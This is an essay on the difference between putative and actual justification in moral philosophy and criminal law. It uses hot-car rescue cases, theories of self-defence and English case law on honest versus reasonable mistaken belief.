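# Putative and actual justification: what an agent must believe and see for an action to be justified

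## Believing an act is justified and its being justified

A person has a putative justification for an act when she believes the act is justified, whether or not she is right. She has an actual justification when the act meets the true conditions of justification. Philosophers and criminal lawyers have long disagreed about what those conditions are, and in particular about how far they concern the mind of the person acting rather than the world outside it.

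A passer-by breaks the window of a parked car on a hot day. Breaking other people's windows is normally wrong, but if a child is overheating on the back seat, most people would want her to do it. She may not know that a child is there, or may believe there is one when there isn't, so there are four cases to distinguish, depending on whether a child is there and whether she believes one is.

| Case | What is in the car | What she has to go on | Why she breaks the glass |
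|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | A child, overheating | She can see the child | To save the child |
| Theft | A child, overheating | She has not noticed the child | To steal a bag |
| Doll | A lifelike doll | It looks just like a child, and she reasonably takes it for one | To save the child she thinks is there |
| Empty car | No child and no doll | Nothing that suggests a child | On a baseless hunch, or for fun |

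Something very like the Doll case happened in Keene, New Hampshire, in July 2016. Someone called the police about an infant left in a car at a shopping plaza, and Lieutenant Jason Short shattered the window with his baton. The infant was a doll, but he noticed that something was off only when he began to breathe into its mouth, KTVU reported in *Lifelike doll in hot car prompts police to smash window* (2016). "It looked like a baby," he told a local station, according to TIME. In Dudley, in the English West Midlands, two officers responding to a similar report tried to trace the car's owner before they smashed a rear window. They feared that a vulnerable mother had deliberately left her baby there, but they too found a doll, The Independent reported. An agent can take more care than most passers-by would and still break a window when there is no child inside.

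"She believed she was justified" explains why the passer-by broke the glass in Rescue, and it explains her act equally well in Doll. In both cases she sees what looks like a small, still body behind hot glass, thinks that a life matters more than a window, and breaks the glass. Her belief moves her to act, and she can hold it just as firmly when it is false, so the explanation leaves open whether she was justified. It would also work in Empty car if she had convinced herself that her hunch was right. It fails in Theft because the thief had no such belief, although a child really was there.

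In Rescue, but not in Doll, she broke the window because a child was inside. A large part of the dispute is whether this difference in explanation matters to justification.

### Reasons that justify, motivate and explain

Some of the difficulty comes from the word "reason", which has several meanings. A justifying reason, which many authors call a normative reason, is a fact that counts in favour of an action. If a child is overheating in a car, that fact is a justifying reason to break the window. A motivating reason is the consideration for which the agent acts, and people often call it simply her reason. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a fact or a mental state. An explanatory reason is anything that explains why she acted, whether or not she acted for it. Alvarez (2008), in *Reasons and the ambiguity of 'belief'*, gives the example of Arthur, who shouts at a traffic warden because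 he is angry. His anger is the reason why he shouted, but his reason for shouting was presumably something the warden had done.

In Rescue, the child's danger favours breaking the window, is the passer-by's reason for breaking it, and helps to explain why she did. But an agent can do what the justifying reasons favour without acting for those reasons. Maria Alvarez and Jonathan Way, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), imagine a Chancellor who taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour, but she introduces it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Her position resembles the thief's, except that she might know that the tax will reduce obesity.

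The standard example of a motive that doesn't justify an act is Othello's. In Shakespeare's play, he kills his wife, Desdemona, because Iago has tricked him into falsely believing that she is unfaithful. Othello's motivating reason is the supposed infidelity, which he dwells on as he decides what to do. But the fact that he believes in the infidelity explains the killing, and his jealousy helps to explain it too. He has no justifying reason, and even a complete account of why he acted, including his own reason, would not help to justify him.

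The passer-by in Doll is wrong only about the facts. If her belief were true, she would have an excellent reason to break the window. Othello is wrong about the facts and also about what his belief would give him reason to do if it were true, because even then he would have no good reason to kill anyone.

Two differences in terminology cause confusion. In *Justifications and Reasons*, the legal philosopher John Gardner calls justifying reasons "guiding" reasons and motivating reasons "explanatory" reasons. An explanatory reason in his sense is a reason for which someone acted, so Othello's jealousy would not count as one. "Putative" also has a narrower use. In Continental European criminal law, as Ghanayim (2007) explains, a putative justification is a mistaken one, so the term would apply to Doll but not to Rescue. In the wider sense, the rescuer also has a putative justification, because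 she believes, correctly, that she is justified.

### What needs a justification, and what an excuse is

The window belongs to someone else, which is a reason against breaking it whatever is behind it. Philosophers call this a pro tanto reason, meaning that it counts to some extent but other reasons may defeat it. Here, the reason to save the child's life easily defeats it. A reason for an act is undefeated if it is permissible to act on and if, together with the other permissible reasons for the act, it weighs at least as much as the reasons against.

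Gardner holds that defeated reasons keep their rational appeal and can leave a person with something to regret. A rescuer can therefore sensibly be sorry about the window and offer to pay for it, even though she would break it again. The police in Keene told the doll's owner that they would pay, but that offer is poor evidence of whether they thought Short had been justified or only blameless, because it makes sense either way.

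Edwards (2025), in *Justification as Excuse Plus*, distinguishes a broad and a narrow sense of "justified". In the broad sense, an act is justified just when it is not impermissible. In the narrow sense, an act is justified when there is a reason against it and there are reasons in its favour which the reasons against do not defeat. If someone joins a friend for a late drink when she has better reason to go to bed early, she is justified in the broad sense, because nothing required her to go to bed and the drink is therefore permissible. She is not justified in the narrow sense, because her reasons for going were defeated by her reasons against. If nobody has any reason to object to an act, it is automatically justified in the broad sense, and the question of whether it is justified in the narrow sense does not arise.

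Moral philosophers often use the broad sense. Conklin, in *A Unified Framework for Moral Appraisal*, reports that most moral theorists count an act as justified if and only if it is not morally wrong. The narrow sense fits the car window case, because someone has destroyed another person's property and must answer for it. Edwards takes the reasons that supply the answer to be facts, which the agent need not be aware of, and he admits that this is controversial. Someone who thinks reasonable belief is enough would say that the passer-by in Doll has an answer too.

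A different way to avoid blame is to offer an excuse. The philosopher J. L. Austin drew the contrast in the 1950s. A person who offers a justification argues that what she did was right, because there was reason to do it. A person who offers an excuse admits that it was wrong and argues that she should not bear the blame, or not all of it. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, Alvarez illustrates this with a poisoned cake. A host who serves it to his guests, through no fault of his own unaware of the poison, has an excuse. A host who knows about the poison, and serves the cake because the guests are psychopaths intent on killing his family, may have a justification. (Some philosophers would say that the innocent host was justified as well, given what he knew.)

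An excuse, then, gives grounds for not blaming an agent without showing that the act was justified. For Edwards, the test is whether she lived up to what others can reasonably expect of a responsible agent. He imagines a man who charges at someone, shouting and waving a samurai sword, but poses no threat. The person he charges at has every reason to believe that she must kill him, and she does so because of that belief. Edwards thinks she has an excuse but no justification, because the facts gave her no reason to kill. Similarly, on Gardner's account of most excuses, the agent justifies her belief that the act was justified, but not the act itself. Both writers distinguish excuses from cases in which someone cannot respond to reasons at all. A toddler who throws a stone through a window, for example, needs no excuse, because nobody expects a toddler to know better.

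If Edwards and Gardner are right, the passer-by in Doll has only an excuse, but much of the law conflicts with this view. Ghanayim observes that Anglo-American sources tend to treat a reasonable mistake about self-defence together with actual self-defence, while Continental lawyers treat the mistake separately. Theorists are similarly divided. Christopher's *Mistake of fact in the objective theory of justification* contrasts a subjective theory, which would justify the mistaken use of force, with two objective theories, which would only excuse it. Paul Robinson's objective theory depends only on the facts, while George Fletcher's requires both that the force was necessary and that the agent believed it was. The dispute is over whether a careful person fooled by a doll was justified, since hardly anyone wants to blame her.

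### Permissible relative to what?

Distinguishing three senses of "permissible" might settle that dispute, since an act could be permissible in one sense and impermissible in another. An act is permissible in the fact-relative sense when it would be permissible if the agent knew all the morally relevant facts. It is permissible in the evidence-relative sense when it would be permissible if she believed what the available evidence gives her decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true. It is permissible in the belief-relative sense when it would be permissible if her actual beliefs about the facts were true. These correspond to three senses of "wrong" that the philosopher Derek Parfit defined in *On What Matters*.

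Breaking the window in Rescue is permissible in all of these senses. In Doll it is impermissible relative to the facts, but permissible relative to the agent's evidence and beliefs. Relative to the facts, the thief may break the window but not take the bag. Relative to her beliefs, she may do neither. Relative to her evidence, she may break the window if the child is in plain view, even though she never looked, but not if the child is hidden under a blanket. In Empty car, breaking the window on a sincere hunch is permissible only relative to the agent's beliefs, and a vandal who breaks it for fun acts impermissibly in all of these senses.

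The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry shows that the verdicts have different uses. Someone who asks for advice usually wants to know what she ought to do given all the facts, while a person deciding afterwards whether to blame her cares more about what she knew or believed.

Not everyone accepts that "wrong" has all these senses. *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, considers a simpler proposal, on which "wrong" has one sense and an act is judged given all the facts, given only the agent's beliefs, or given only her evidence. It concludes that "given only" makes no sense. What you ought to do when a child is drowning in front of you depends on whether two more are drowning behind you, and no world contains just the one fact. The article is left with Parfit's list, though with little enthusiasm. The objection seems weaker against Parfit's own definitions,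 which concern a whole imagined situation in which the agent's beliefs are true, although someone still has to decide how to fill in the parts she has no beliefs about.

Distinguishing these senses leaves open which of them bears on whether the passer-by was justified, and whether her motive also matters. One answer is that the facts suffice, so breaking the window is justified if a child is overheating in the car, whatever the passer-by knows or wants. Another is that reasonable belief suffices, so a passer-by with good grounds to think a child is inside is justified even if she finds a doll. A third is that the justifying reason must also be the agent's reason, which means that the child must be in danger and the passer-by must break the window because of that danger.

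## The view that facts alone justify

Paul Robinson, an American law professor who also drafts criminal codes, is the best-known defender of the view that the facts alone justify. He calls it the "deeds" theory, in contrast to "reasons" theories, on which justification depends on what the agent believed or why she acted. On Robinson's theory, an act is justified if it does no net harm to society. Breaking the window is therefore justified in Rescue and Theft, where a child is overheating, but not in Doll or Empty car. The passer-by in Doll has an excuse, and the thief may still be guilty of an attempt despite his justification for breaking the window.

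Thorburn (2008), in *Justifications, Powers, and Authority*, traces the theory to Robinson's reading of the harm principle, on which the state may forbid only conduct that causes more harm than it prevents. A ban on breaking other people's windows is imprecise, because it covers a whole class of acts that only tend to do more harm than good. Justifications provide exceptions for particular acts that do more good than harm. Robinson applied this to a real case in which a thief stole a bag, found a bomb in it and handed it to the police. Under the traditional rule, the thief has no justification because he took the bag for gain. Robinson thinks he should have one, because the bomb would almost certainly have killed many people if he had left it there.

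As Thorburn reports, the legal philosopher Antony Duff objects that this leaves no separate category of justification. If a harmful act that prevents greater harm counts as harmless, it was never an offence, and there is nothing to justify. This seems a fair criticism of offsetting one harm against another, since the owner of a window broken to save a child has still lost something.

But the facts-alone view does not require adding up consequences. Hurd (1999), in *Justification and Excuse, Wrongdoing and Culpability*, holds that an act is justified if and only if our best moral theory permits it, regardless of what the agent believes. She leaves open whether that theory is based on consequences or duties. Beliefs and intentions bear on the agent's culpability, which is separate from whether the act is right or wrong. The four car cases illustrate the four possible combinations: the rescuer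 acts rightly and is not culpable, the thief acts rightly but is culpable, the passer-by in Doll acts wrongly but is not culpable, and the vandal in Empty car acts wrongly and is culpable.

Hurd also argues that an account of justification has to start with the facts. Suppose an act were justified just when the agent reasonably believed it was. To hold that belief, she would need some idea of what makes an act justified, and that idea can't just be "my believing that it is". To be reasonable, her belief must also be supported by evidence, and evidence has to be evidence of something. This argument defeats the bare formula, but it is weaker against the view that the passer-by is justified if she reasonably believes that *a child is overheating*. That belief is about a child rather than about justification, so there is no circle. Even so, anyone who holds this view must first accept that a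 child's overheating is the kind of fact that favours breaking the glass, and the agent's beliefs do not make it one.

### Telling people what they may do

Robinson's main argument concerns the purpose of criminal law. In *Rules of Conduct and Principles of Adjudication*, Robinson separates two of the law's functions. Rules of conduct tell the public in advance what they may and may not do. Principles of adjudication guide judges and juries when they later assess blame. "You may break a car window to save a child from the heat" would be a rule of conduct, and "Do not punish someone fooled by a lifelike doll" would be a principle of adjudication.

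Robinson argues that justifications belong with the rules of conduct because they state the exceptions to the law's prohibitions, so they should describe what we want people to do. In *Objective Versus Subjective Justification*, Robinson (2009) objects that conduct counts as justified under a belief-based definition even when we would not want others to repeat it, such as smashing a window to rescue a doll. Chin, in *Unjustified*, likewise quotes a definition on which justified conduct is to be "encouraged (or at least tolerated)" in similar circumstances in future.

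What we want the next officer to do depends on what counts as similar circumstances. We would want the window left alone if the circumstances are that the car contains a doll, but we would want the officer to break it, as Lieutenant Short did in Keene, if they are that something exactly like a baby is lying still behind hot glass. Robinson could answer that we want it broken only because acting on such appearances usually saves real children. That is surely true, but it doesn't settle how to word the rule. A person can follow a rule about overheating children only by going on what she can see and hear, so "break the window if a child is overheating" and "break the window if you have good grounds to think so" lead her to do the same thing when she has to decide.

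A further argument is that acquittals become ambiguous if the law uses "justified" both for real rescues and for reasonable mistakes. If a jury had acquitted Short of criminal damage, the verdict could have meant that he did what officers ought to do, or that he did something they ought not to do but was not to blame. Robinson, in *Drafting a Code of Adjudication*, treats such ambiguity as destructive to criminal justice. The textbook section *Justification versus Excuse* similarly holds that the law should send the moral messages it intends to send. The worry is slight for a car window but much greater when the police have shot an unarmed man, because people who hear that the shooting was justified may think the law approves of it.

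The remedy, though, is for juries to state their grounds, which they could do under any labels. A verdict of "justified by reasonable belief" would be as clear as "excused by reasonable belief". The argument gives the law good reason to distinguish the two kinds of case, but not to reserve the word "justified" for one of them. In *Competing Theories of Justification*, Robinson (1996) also thinks the deeds theory gives results that are more just and closer to shared intuitions. He later cited a survey to support the claim about intuitions in *Testing Competing Theories* (2013).

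### When both sides claim to be justified

The two versions of the rule do differ for someone who knows the agent is mistaken. Suppose the doll's owner comes out of the shop and sees a stranger about to swing a hammer at her car. There is no time to explain, so she grabs his arm. Most people would say she may do this. Could the stranger also have been justified in swinging the hammer?

The usual version of this argument has higher stakes. Hurd describes a woman who reasonably believes that a man circling her house means to kill her and that she can save herself only by shooting him. He is actually reading the meter. The argument that she is not justified goes as follows.

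1. Suppose that reasonable belief is enough, so that she is justified in shooting.
2. Justified force is lawful, and the law allows self-defence only against unlawful force.
3. The meter-reader therefore may not defend himself.
4. But he has done nothing wrong, and nobody thinks he must stand there and let her shoot him.
5. If we let him shoot back, he is justified too, and each of them is justified in trying to stop the other.
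6. Two people in such a conflict cannot both be justified.
7. So she was not justified, and has at most an excuse.

The encyclopedia entry *Justification* explains why the last step solves the problem. A person has no right to fight off police who are lawfully arresting him, because their force is justified. He does have a right to fight off an insane attacker, because the attacker has only an excuse and the attack remains unlawful. If the woman's mistake is also only an excuse, the meter-reader regains his right of self-defence. Treating her mistake this way also makes clear whom a bystander should help. *Mistake of fact in the objective theory of justification* discusses, among other anomalies, that if both sides are justified, an onlooker may use force in support of either side, even against the innocent victim.

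Step 6 is Fletcher's "incompatibility thesis", which holds that it is "logically impossible for both sides in a conflict to be justified". On this view, if one person is justified in doing something, nobody else can be justified in preventing it.

Even if the thesis is true, it shows only that belief is not enough. Fletcher himself doesn't think the facts are enough, since he also requires that the agent know of them. To get from his thesis to the facts-alone view, one needs a stronger test, which Hurd defends: an act is justified if *and only if* it would be wrong for others to interfere with it. By this test, the thief is justified in breaking the window, because a bystander who has seen the child would do wrong to hold him back. But the child's danger is enough to explain why the bystander should not interfere. The bystander also ought not to catch a falling branch that was about to break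 the same window, even though a branch cannot be justified.

Others reply that we should drop the thesis. *Mistake of fact in the objective theory of justification* reports two versions of this reply. One is that incompatible justifications are no serious flaw, and the other is that they also arise under the objective theory.

The case for the first version depends on what "justified" implies. If it implies that other people have a duty not to interfere, then two opponents cannot both be justified, and Fletcher is right about the logic. If it implies only that the agent does no wrong, both can be justified without contradiction. For example, two passengers may each try to reach the last seat on a train before the other, and neither does wrong.

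For the second version, philosophers of war offer a case in which nobody is mistaken. A bomber crew has to destroy a military target to save many lives, and the bombs will also kill some innocent villagers nearby. We can grant that the facts justify the raid. Many philosophers think the villagers may still shoot the plane down if that is the only way to save themselves, though some, including Victor Tadros, disagree. If the villagers may shoot, the facts alone can justify both sides.

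Kent Greenawalt, who thinks that reasonable belief is enough, offered further counterexamples, and Hurd answers them. In one, John and Mike, both very weak, are about to stab each other. John attacked first, so Mike is defending himself. Arnold, who is very strong, seizes both by the wrist. Arnold seems justified in stopping Mike, and Mike seems to have been justified too. Hurd replies that Mike was not justified, because Arnold was about to step in and Mike therefore had no need of his knife. In another example, a guard stops a prisoner who is fleeing a serious threat and means to give himself up once he is safe. Hurd first answers that the guard acts wrongly but blamelessly. Yet she allows that a guard's role might make it right to stop every escape, even a justified one, in which case the test based on interference would fail.

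Anyone who wants to call the passer-by in Doll justified can therefore give up step 6 and say that the owner may still grab his arm. Calling an act justified would then no longer imply that others must not interfere. Step 2 would also have to change to allow self-defence against some justified attacks. *Justification* concedes that the law could be changed in this way. The argument shows that justifying the mistaken attacker is inconsistent with the law's present assumptions taken together, not that it is logically impossible.

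### What a deliberating agent looks at

Moral philosophers have reached a related view by thinking about advice. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. She thought it would be very odd to tell him that it depends on his intentions, so that he may drop the bombs if he would be aiming at the factory but not if he would be aiming at the children. He needs to think about the war, the factory and the hospital, and examining his own motives won't help him.

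T. M. Scanlon developed the point in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) by distinguishing two uses of a moral principle. In the deliberative use, we answer the question "May I do this?" by using the principle to pick out the considerations that count for and against. In the critical use, we ask whether someone gave those considerations their proper weight when she decided. Intentions usually matter only to the critical use, so a person can decide badly and still do something permissible. Scanlon allows exceptions, such as when an intention helps predict what someone will do. A thief who only wants the bag, for example, may well leave the child where she is.

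If Thomson and Scanlon are right, the thief's greed does not make it impermissible to break the window, so it does not prevent the act from being justified in the broad sense, which simply means permissible. The implications for the narrow sense, which Edwards ties to undefeated reasons, are less clear. Thomson's argument suggests that motives seldom add to the reasons for or against an act, but it doesn't rule out also requiring the agent to act for one of the undefeated reasons. According to Thorburn, Fletcher and Gardner impose this requirement in reply to Robinson. They grant that such an act may be *justifiable*, because someone could have done it for a good reason, but deny that this agent was *justified* in doing it.

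Steinhoff (2015), in *Shortcomings of and Alternatives to the Rights-Forfeiture Theory of Justified Self-Defense*, gives another reason for caution. He argues that the conditions under which an attacker loses his right not to be harmed can differ from those under which a defender is justified in harming him, and that the defender's state of mind may matter only to her justification. By the same reasoning, the car's owner might have no complaint about the broken window even if the thief was not justified in breaking it.

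The argument from deliberation is also of little help with cases of ignorance. When the passer-by asks herself whether she may break the glass, she looks into the car rather than into her own mind, as Thomson would expect. But she can go only on what she sees there, and in Doll she sees what looks like a child. The thief never considers the child. An adviser who knew everything would tell the thief to break the window and the passer-by to leave it alone, but neither has such an adviser.

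### Risk and self-defence

In *Will the Real Paul Robinson Please Stand Up?*, the legal theorist Kimberly Kessler Ferzan argues that Robinson relies on the agent's perspective whenever he deals with risk, even though his theory is meant to exclude it. She compares three people who each act reasonably on a false belief.

Alex is driving when his passenger, Betty, turns green and begins to vomit. He thinks her life is in danger, so he speeds to the hospital and runs a red light, but she only has a hangover. Darryl shoots Carl just as Carl raises a knife to throw at him, but Carl would have changed his mind and not thrown it. Ellen is jogging when a man runs up behind her and grabs her arm. She stabs him, but he was returning her keys.

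By Ferzan's account, Robinson's theory gives Ellen only an excuse, because nobody was attacking her. But it justifies Darryl, because Robinson thinks it unfair to make a defender wait and bear the risk that the attacker will carry out the attack. Alex needs no defence. Robinson says that a person creates a "prohibited risk" only if a reasonable person would not judge the risk to be justified by the circumstances, and a reasonable person would have driven as Alex did. Yet the facts did not justify what any of the three did. Ferzan concludes that Robinson must treat reasonable mistakes the same way in every case, either allowing for them in the rules of conduct or excluding them.

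Robinson can't easily avoid this by removing the reasonable person from his definition of risk. To someone who knew everything, there would be no risks, because they would already know which journeys end in a crash. A rule written from that standpoint would forbid exactly those journeys, and no driver could use it.

He might try to separate Darryl from Ellen on the ground that Carl really was attacking and only his next move was uncertain, whereas Ellen was wrong about what was already happening. This has some appeal, but it doesn't help with Alex, because Betty's hangover was also a present fact. His other option is to be as strict as Hurd, who holds that Mike is not justified, because Arnold is about to intervene. Darryl would then have only an excuse, and so would the passer-by in Rescue if the child's mother was a few steps behind with the key in her hand.

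Without that strictness, the deeds theory treats a single mistake in two ways. Suppose an officer hears that there is a baby in a hot car, runs a red light to get there, sees what any careful person would take for a baby, and breaks the window, but the "baby" is a doll. The officer broke no rule of conduct by running the light, according to Robinson's account of risk, but did break one by breaking the window, according to Robinson's account of justification.

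## The view that reasonable belief is enough

A person is justified in doing something, on this view, if she reasonably believes something that would justify it if true. The officer was therefore justified both in running the red light and in breaking the window. The passer-by in Doll also passes this test, because she has good grounds to think that a child is overheating. In Empty car, someone who breaks the glass on a baseless hunch fails it, even if the hunch is sincere.

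### What would she be excusing?

Kent Greenawalt, an American law professor, defended this view in 1984. According to Hurd, Greenawalt distinguishes "warranted" actions from unwarranted actions for which the agent is not to blame. An action is warranted if the agent had good reasons for it at the time. One of his cases is based on that of Young, a New Yorker who saw two men struggling with a teenage boy and went to the boy's aid. The men were plain-clothes police officers making a lawful arrest. New York's highest court upheld Young's conviction for assault, but Greenawalt thinks he "is to be praised, not blamed", and that we would want others to do the same if they had to judge such a scene instantly.

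Praising someone for an action is hard to reconcile with excusing her for it, because someone who offers an excuse admits that she did wrong. A witness who lies in court because a gang has threatened her has something to excuse, because she knew she was lying and we would have preferred the truth, even if most of us would have lied too. The passer-by in Doll did not put the doll in the car. She looked in, saw what anyone would have seen, and correctly judged that a life matters more than a window. If she judged as well as anyone could have, it is hard to find a fault for her to excuse.

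The view is especially persuasive when nobody could have known that the agent's belief was false. In another of Greenawalt's examples, a firefighter burns down a row of houses to make a firebreak, reasonably believing that nothing else will save the town. The forest fire then burns itself out before reaching the firebreak. If justification depends only on the facts, the firefighter acted wrongly because of something that had not yet happened at the time.

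Greenawalt also thinks an act can be justified even though it infringes someone's right. Suppose strong evidence suggests that Megan committed a murder, a judge issues a warrant, and an officer arrests her, but she is innocent. Greenawalt holds that she has a right not to be arrested, that the officer is justified in arresting her, and that she is not justified in fighting back. Few people would say that the officer needs an excuse. A defender of the facts-alone view might reply that the officer, unlike the passer-by, has a warrant, and that the warrant is itself a fact. But the judge issued it because of the evidence, so misleading evidence still helped make the arrest permissible. If Greenawalt is right, the doll's owner can still claim the price of a new window even though the passer-by was justified in breaking the old one.

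Hurd believes that her theory can respect these intuitions about praise and blame, because it separates culpability from wrongdoing. She also warns against tying legal terms to the language of "daily gossip", which may blur distinctions the law needs. The law can give its words special meanings, but Hurd's test for justification depends on our best moral theory, and ordinary judgments about who did wrong are much of the evidence for such a theory.

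In *Justifications and excuses* (2005), the philosopher Marcia Baron traces part of the disagreement to two ways of understanding "her action was justified". Some people take it to mean that acts of this type are usually prohibited but this one was permissible. Baron takes it to mean that *she* was justified in doing it. It is natural to check what was in the car if the question is whether breaking the window was permissible, and to ask what evidence she had if the question is about her. Baron thinks that people who understand the sentence as being about the person are far more likely to require reasonable belief instead of truth.

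Baron also argues that we need this concept whether or not we call it "justified", and that it does not reduce to excuse. Suppose another passer-by glimpses a blanket through the glass, panics and smashes the window. We might forgive her completely, but only the passer-by in Doll could say that breaking the window was sensible given what she had seen. Saying only that both have an excuse leaves out that difference.

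### Acting on the evidence one has

Agents can act only on the evidence they have, so they may be unable to use a standard that depends on facts hidden from them. Re'em Segev's *Justification Under Uncertainty* (2012), which Barbara Levenbook reviewed for Jotwell, gives the example of a nurse who does not know whether a cup holds medicine or poison. Judged by the facts, the nurse should encourage the patient to drink if it is medicine but not if it is poison. This is true, but it does not help the nurse decide what to do without knowing what the cup holds.

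Sometimes an agent even knows that the sensible choice is not the one the facts most favour. Imagine a child is slumped against one of the two side windows of a hot car, and the glass is too dark for the passer-by to tell which. She can get the child out fastest by breaking the opposite side window, but if she breaks the one the child is leaning on, she will drive glass into the child's face. Breaking the back window is safe but a little slower. Suppose the fast rescue has a value of 10, the slower rescue 9 and the injury −100. If the child is equally likely to be on either side, breaking a side window has an expected value of ½ × 10 + ½ × (−100) = −45, while breaking the back window has a certain value of 9. She should clearly break the back window, although she knows that someone who could see through the glass would choose a side one. The philosopher Frank Jackson made cases of this kind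 well known with an example about a doctor choosing between drugs.

Michael Zimmerman's theory of obligation gives the same answer. As Littlejohn explains in *The Unity of Reason*, Zimmerman holds that we ought to do whatever is prospectively best, given our evidence about what might happen and how good or bad it would be. By this standard, the passer-by in Doll ought to break the window, and is not merely permitted to.

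Someone who thinks that justification depends on the facts can agree that breaking the back window is a good strategy for a person who cannot see the child through the dark glass. This leaves open whether following a good strategy justifies the result or only makes it blameless. Segev concludes that the two conceptions address different questions. The objective one concerns what morality requires in the situation as it is, while the subjective one concerns what a person with partial information should do and how to evaluate her afterwards. Segev still thinks that a person can justify an act by showing that she had good grounds to believe it complied with a correct moral standard, and that this justification should count against criminal liability.

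The argument from guidance may also support too weak a standard. People misjudge evidence as well as facts, and a careless passer-by who is convinced that a coat is a child cannot, at that moment, act on anything better than her conviction. If a standard must be one she can follow at that moment, honest belief seems to be enough. The best reply is that a requirement of reasonable belief guides people earlier, while they are still making up their minds. Levenbook notes that someone with partial information should sometimes inquire further before acting. If the passer-by can look through another window in five seconds, she should usually do that before breaking one.

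### Honest belief and reasonable belief

A belief is honest if the person really holds it, and reasonable if she also has adequate grounds for it. Legal systems differ on which they require. Most of the cases concern self-defence or the defence of others, where a mistake can be fatal.

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures, makes justification depend first on what the person believes. Under its general lesser-evil rule, conduct that a person "believes to be necessary" to avoid a harm is "justifiable" if that harm is greater than the one the law against that conduct is meant to prevent. Its self-defence rule also refers to the person's belief, and neither rule requires the belief to be reasonable. But a person who was reckless or negligent in forming the belief loses the justification if recklessness or negligence is enough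 for the offence charged. Someone who kills because she carelessly thinks she is under deadly attack can therefore have a defence to murder but not to negligent homicide.

English criminal law accepts an honest mistake even if it is unreasonable. In *R v Williams (Gladstone)* (1983), a Court of Appeal case, a man called Mason saw a youth seize a woman's handbag, caught him, knocked him down and twisted his arm behind his back. Gladstone Williams, who saw only the later part of this, said he got off his bus and punched Mason to save the youth from a beating. Mason had falsely told Williams that he was a police officer, but could not produce a warrant card. The trial judge told the jury that Williams needed reasonable grounds for his belief, and they convicted him.

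The appeal judges rejected the requirement that the belief be reasonable. According to the case digest *Regina v Williams (Gladstone)*, Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, said that the unreasonableness of a belief is relevant to whether the defendant really held it. If he did hold it, this is "neither here nor there". Parliament put the rule into statute in 2008, as the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Officer W80) v Director General* (2023) recounts. The courts make an exception for mistakes caused by voluntary drinking or drug-taking.

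This rule determines whether a person is guilty, and it is poor evidence that an honest mistake makes an act justified. Lord Lane reasoned that a defendant would otherwise be convicted for negligence. When the Privy Council approved the rule in *Beckford v The Queen* (1988), Lord Griffiths reasoned that a person who genuinely believes in facts that would justify self-defence if true does not intend to act unlawfully. Neither reason implies that Williams was right to punch Mason. The trial judge had told the jury that Williams's use of force would be "excused" if he had the required belief.

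In *Ashley v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2008), the House of Lords refused to extend the criminal law's honest-belief rule to civil claims. During an armed raid in 1998, PC Christopher Sherwood entered James Ashley's dark bedroom and within seconds shot him. Ashley was naked and unarmed. At Sherwood's murder trial, the judge directed the jury to acquit him because there was no evidence to disprove self-defence. When Ashley's father and son sued for battery, the Law Lords held that a mistaken belief in the need for self-defence had to be reasonable as well as honest. Lord Scott explained that criminal law is concerned with whom to punish, but tort law must balance one person's rights against another's. He thought it would be "a travesty" to tell the victim of an unreasonable mistake that the attack was lawful.

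In English civil law, a reasonable mistake can defeat the victim's claim, so the law comes close to treating reasonable belief as a justification. But this position may not be secure. Fordham (2009), in *A Policeman, a Gun, and a Fatal Mistake*, notes that Lord Scott suggested he would have preferred to require a real attack or a real and imminent risk of one. Two other judges left open the possibility of such a requirement, but the Ashleys had not pressed for it.

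The two tests can lead to opposite conclusions about the same shooting. In December 2015, an officer known as W80 shot Jermaine Baker, who was sitting in a car as part of a plot to free two prisoners. W80 said he thought Baker was reaching for a gun, but Baker's bag contained no gun, and there was only an imitation one in the back of the car. A public inquiry applied the criminal test, accepted that W80's belief was honest, and found the killing lawful. The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct, had ordered misconduct proceedings because it considered the belief unreasonable. The Supreme Court held in 2023 that the civil test applied to those proceedings (Godwin and Fulford 2025, *Recommendations by Tim Godwin and Adrian Fulford to the Lord Chancellor*).

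Their review led the government to reverse that position for later cases. The criminal test has applied to police misconduct since 30 June 2026, according to the IOPC (2026). The new wording, given in Weightmans' *Police misconduct and use of force*, says officers may use force only when they "honestly believe this to be necessary", and the force should still be necessary, proportionate and reasonable. The government's explanation, quoted in the IOPC's *Policy on use of force in transitional cases*, mentions "split-second and uncertain circumstances". But a reasonableness test can already allow for those, because a belief that would be careless after a minute's thought can be reasonable when an officer has half a second to form it. Godwin and Fulford were also worried about morale and a shortage of firearms officers. Those worries may be a good reason not to discipline an officer for an honest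 but careless mistake, but they don't show that the officer was justified.

### Blameless without being justified

The main objection to the reasonable-belief view is that even a reasonable mistake only excuses an action and does not justify it. Alvarez and Littlejohn (2017), in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, hold that we should excuse someone who unknowingly puts arsenic in a guest's tea, but that she was still obliged not to. They say that if ignorance removed the obligation, it would function as a "crypto-justification". They assume there that ignorance does not remove it, so the objection needs an argument from elsewhere.

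Littlejohn argues in *The Unity of Reason* that if you tell people a rope bridge is safe and it collapses under them, you learn too late that you should not have told them so. The epistemologists Timothy Williamson and Keith DeRose also hold that a false assertion made on good evidence is excused but not warranted. Littlejohn thinks people resist the word "excuse" because they associate it with insanity or brainwashing. If an excuse can instead show that someone's rational capacities were working properly, calling the passer-by in Doll excused implies no defect in her judgment. This is a good answer to the complaint that she has nothing to excuse, because the excuse is for breaking the window and not for the reasoning that led her to break it.

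Littlejohn rejects the compromise that she justifiably *believed* she should break the window but was not justified in breaking it. If it was right for her to conclude "I should break it", it is odd to say that she should then have refrained. The reasonable-belief view uses this connection to argue from the justified belief to the justified act, whereas Littlejohn uses it to argue from the unjustified act to the unjustified belief. If you pour petrol into a friend's glass, thinking it is gin, you shouldn't serve the drink, so your belief that you should serve it is not justified either, although it may be reasonable.

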